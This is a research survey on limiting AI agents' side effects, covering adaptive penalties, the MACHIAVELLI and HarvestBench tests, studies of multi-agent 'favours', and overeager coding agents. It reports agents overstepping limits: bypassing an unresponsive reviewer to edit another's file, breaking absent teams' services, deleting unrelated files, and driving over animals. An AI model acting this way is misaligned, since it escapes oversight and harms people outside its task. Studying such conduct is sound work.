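The proof uses the adjustment rule, which changes λ by η(ℓ − α) at each step. The total loss above the target therefore equals the net rise in λ divided by η. The value of λ cannot exceed λ* by more than η, because once it reaches λ* the agent takes only the default, which causes no loss. In the server example, λ* is 2, and the bound is 31% after 100 steps and 12.1% after 1,000. The actual rate after 100 steps is 13%.

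This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires a default action that is always safe, evaluators whose scores distinguish every other action from that default, and a program that observes the loss after every step. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D steps adds only D/n to the bound, and that random errors in detecting violations tend to average out. Consistent errors don't average out, so if the detector missed half of all violations, the true rate could settle at twice the target.

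They tested the method on two MACHIAVELLI games, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five evaluators used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These games have no option to do nothing, so the default was the available action with the fewest violations.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*, violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*, violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
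| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

In the first game, a 10% target halved the violations. Reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, which was less than the reported spread between runs. In the second game, reward fell by about a quarter with the same target. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a separate coding test with a deliberately misaligned agent.

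Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, and those judgements determined both the default and the loss. The bottom row is therefore zero by construction, and the other rows omit any violation that Sonnet overlooked. The loss counted violations beyond those of the least harmful option, so it could exceed 1, but the theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

A gridworld test provides some evidence for adjusting the weight λ instead of fixing it. The agent has to cross the grid to a goal without harming wildlife, which is dense in summer and sparse in winter. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the agent with the fixed weight, at almost the same violation rate. In one winter comparison, however, the agent with the adjustable weight explored more and did more harm (55 against 19).

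The method controls an average, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that wiped a company's backups once in 10,000 steps would be far below all of these targets, and λ would rise only after the agent had wiped them.

### Favours between agents

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a simpler penalty, written into the prompt. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have separate tasks in a shared code repository. Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns, and the rules require her to request it from a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. Bob has permission to edit the file, so he can make the change for her, but that would bypass the review. The researchers call such an edit a favour.

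Some of the tasks are designed so that the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team. For example, Alice may need to fetch 1,000 items at once, but a shared setting allows only 100. Raising the shared limit affects every service, while adding a separate limit for Alice's service harms nobody.

Nobody told the agents to help each other or rewarded them for it, but across four models they did favours in 58.8% of the task sequences, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks caused harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually found the safe change, and at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks were harmful, compared with up to 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

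The researchers then tried to reduce the harm using one model, GPT-6 Luna. Agents normally earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. Under the harm penalty, every agent also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and the prompt included a running record of these losses. Two other versions deducted nothing but gave the agents a report before their next task. In one, the report listed the broken tests and the files responsible. In the other, it also identified the exact edit. Each version covered 200 trap tasks.

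| Version | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Number of harmful favours | Success of the agent needing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 77.5% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 70.5% |
| Report naming the files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 83.0% |
| Report naming the exact edit | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, partly by making the agents less helpful. In one case, Bob endorsed a change but didn't make it, although he had made the same change safely without the penalty. The more detailed report reduced harm almost as much and left the agents more willing to help. The lost points may not account for all of the penalty's effect, since the agents could also see from the record of losses how many tests had broken.

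Prompting the agents to make only the changes that their own tasks needed eliminated favours, but the agent that needed help then failed every task. Telling them to send requests only to the reviewer was less effective, because Bob could still see the requests in a shared channel and carried them out unasked in 61% of tasks.

A working reviewer was better than any of these instructions. In a separate comparison, Choudhury and colleagues found that keeping the reviewer available throughout eliminated favours and raised the success rate of the agent that needed help from 54% to 93%.

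### What agents pay to avoid harm

Under the harm penalty, the agents were told exactly what they would lose. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents will give up to avoid a harm that their goal doesn't mention. Nine models drove simulated tractors to bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units. Hitting a rock used 10 units. The tractors had enough fuel to collect the whole harvest without hitting anything.

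One version of the instructions listed crops and teamwork as the scoring criteria. Another added morality, without defining it or mentioning animals. The table shows how often six reasoning models drove over an animal in their path.

| Model | Morality not mentioned | Morality included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.6% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 4.5% |
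| GPT-5 mini | 91.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 38.7% |

All nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls and responded to a stated penalty. Hitting animals carried no stated penalty, and most of the models spared them only when the instructions mentioned morality. Two small models without reasoning drove over most of the animals either way.

The models drove over fewer animals when the prompt said that the treatment of animals counted towards the score than when it made a general appeal to morality. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 19.0% of animals with the morality instruction and 0.6% with the scoring instruction. For Haiku 4.5, the rates were 7.5% and 0.4%.

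Sonnet 5 also drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel, from 17% of them at 1 unit to 38.7% at 8 units. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when swerving used the most fuel. Some models drove over animals even when swerving used no fuel.

The morality instruction was also fragile. Adding four bullet points that explained how the tractor worked, without mentioning animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. An irrelevant passage of the same length didn't have this effect. With its reasoning switched off, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3% of animals despite the instruction.

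The instruction also did not protect everything a person might consider a moral matter. The models took about as much of a neighbour's corn with it as without it. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game paused to offer an explicit choice about each animal but not about the theft.

### Written principles and permissions

OpenAI asks models, in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, to limit side effects, prefer actions that are easy to reverse and not accumulate resources as an end in itself. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in their 2026 constitution, to take particular care before destructive actions when working on their own. Neither document assigns a numerical value to side effects, so a model has to judge how much of a task to give up to avoid them.

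More specific instructions can change behaviour considerably. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents harmless requests and recorded out-of-scope actions, such as deleting unrelated files. When the prompt stated what the user had authorised, Claude Code took no such actions. When the researchers removed that statement from the same tasks, its rate of out-of-scope actions was 17.1%. Safety tests that state what is authorised may therefore make agents look more cautious than they would be with ordinary users, who seldom write such statements.

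Users could instead provide an exact list of the tools an agent may use. In *OverAct* (2026), such lists greatly reduced unnecessary tool use without lowering task completion. These results are a best case, because whoever writes the list has to know in advance which tools the task requires.

A model can also write its own restrictions. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program prompts the model to list three to five safety rules for the task, such as leaving protected files alone. The program then generates several plans and prompts the model to combine the better ones and revise the worse ones. GPT-4o ranks the results, and the program stops if every plan breaks the rules.

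On simulated tasks with tools, this reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.22% to 6.99%, while its helpfulness score fell only from 7.57 to 7.28. An existing defence reached the same rate, but with a helpfulness score of 4.17. However, GPT-4 is an old model, and it also judged what was unsafe.

### Penalties during training

None of these methods changes the model's weights. Developers use penalties in training, including KL penalties, but the ones they disclose may have little to do with side effects. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes deductions for unnecessarily long answers, format violations and faulty tool calls, such as calls with invalid names. A correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder would not trigger any of these deductions.

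*RLVP* (2026) provides more direct evidence on penalising harmful actions in training. Its training method rewards the agent for the final result but deducts points for breaking rules along the way. The rules include reading something before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents rewarded only for results learned to solve the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every run. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero and success remained high.

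In a harder test, a model with 4 billion weights ran real commands on a computer, where it could delete files or databases. The penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. The model also took about 13 productive actions per run, compared with four without the penalty, so it hadn't simply become passive. But it rarely solved the tasks whether or not it was trained with the penalty, so the test doesn't show whether a more capable agent would keep its success rate.

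A strong penalty on tool use early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help, according to *Learning When Not to Act* (2026).

Trained caution may not carry over to new tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models that learned to ask for confirmation before risky actions. Models trained without labels describing each tool's effects associated the habit with particular tool names and lost much of it when the tools were new. One remedy was to put the labels in the tool descriptions, where the model could read them. None of the trained models learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear.
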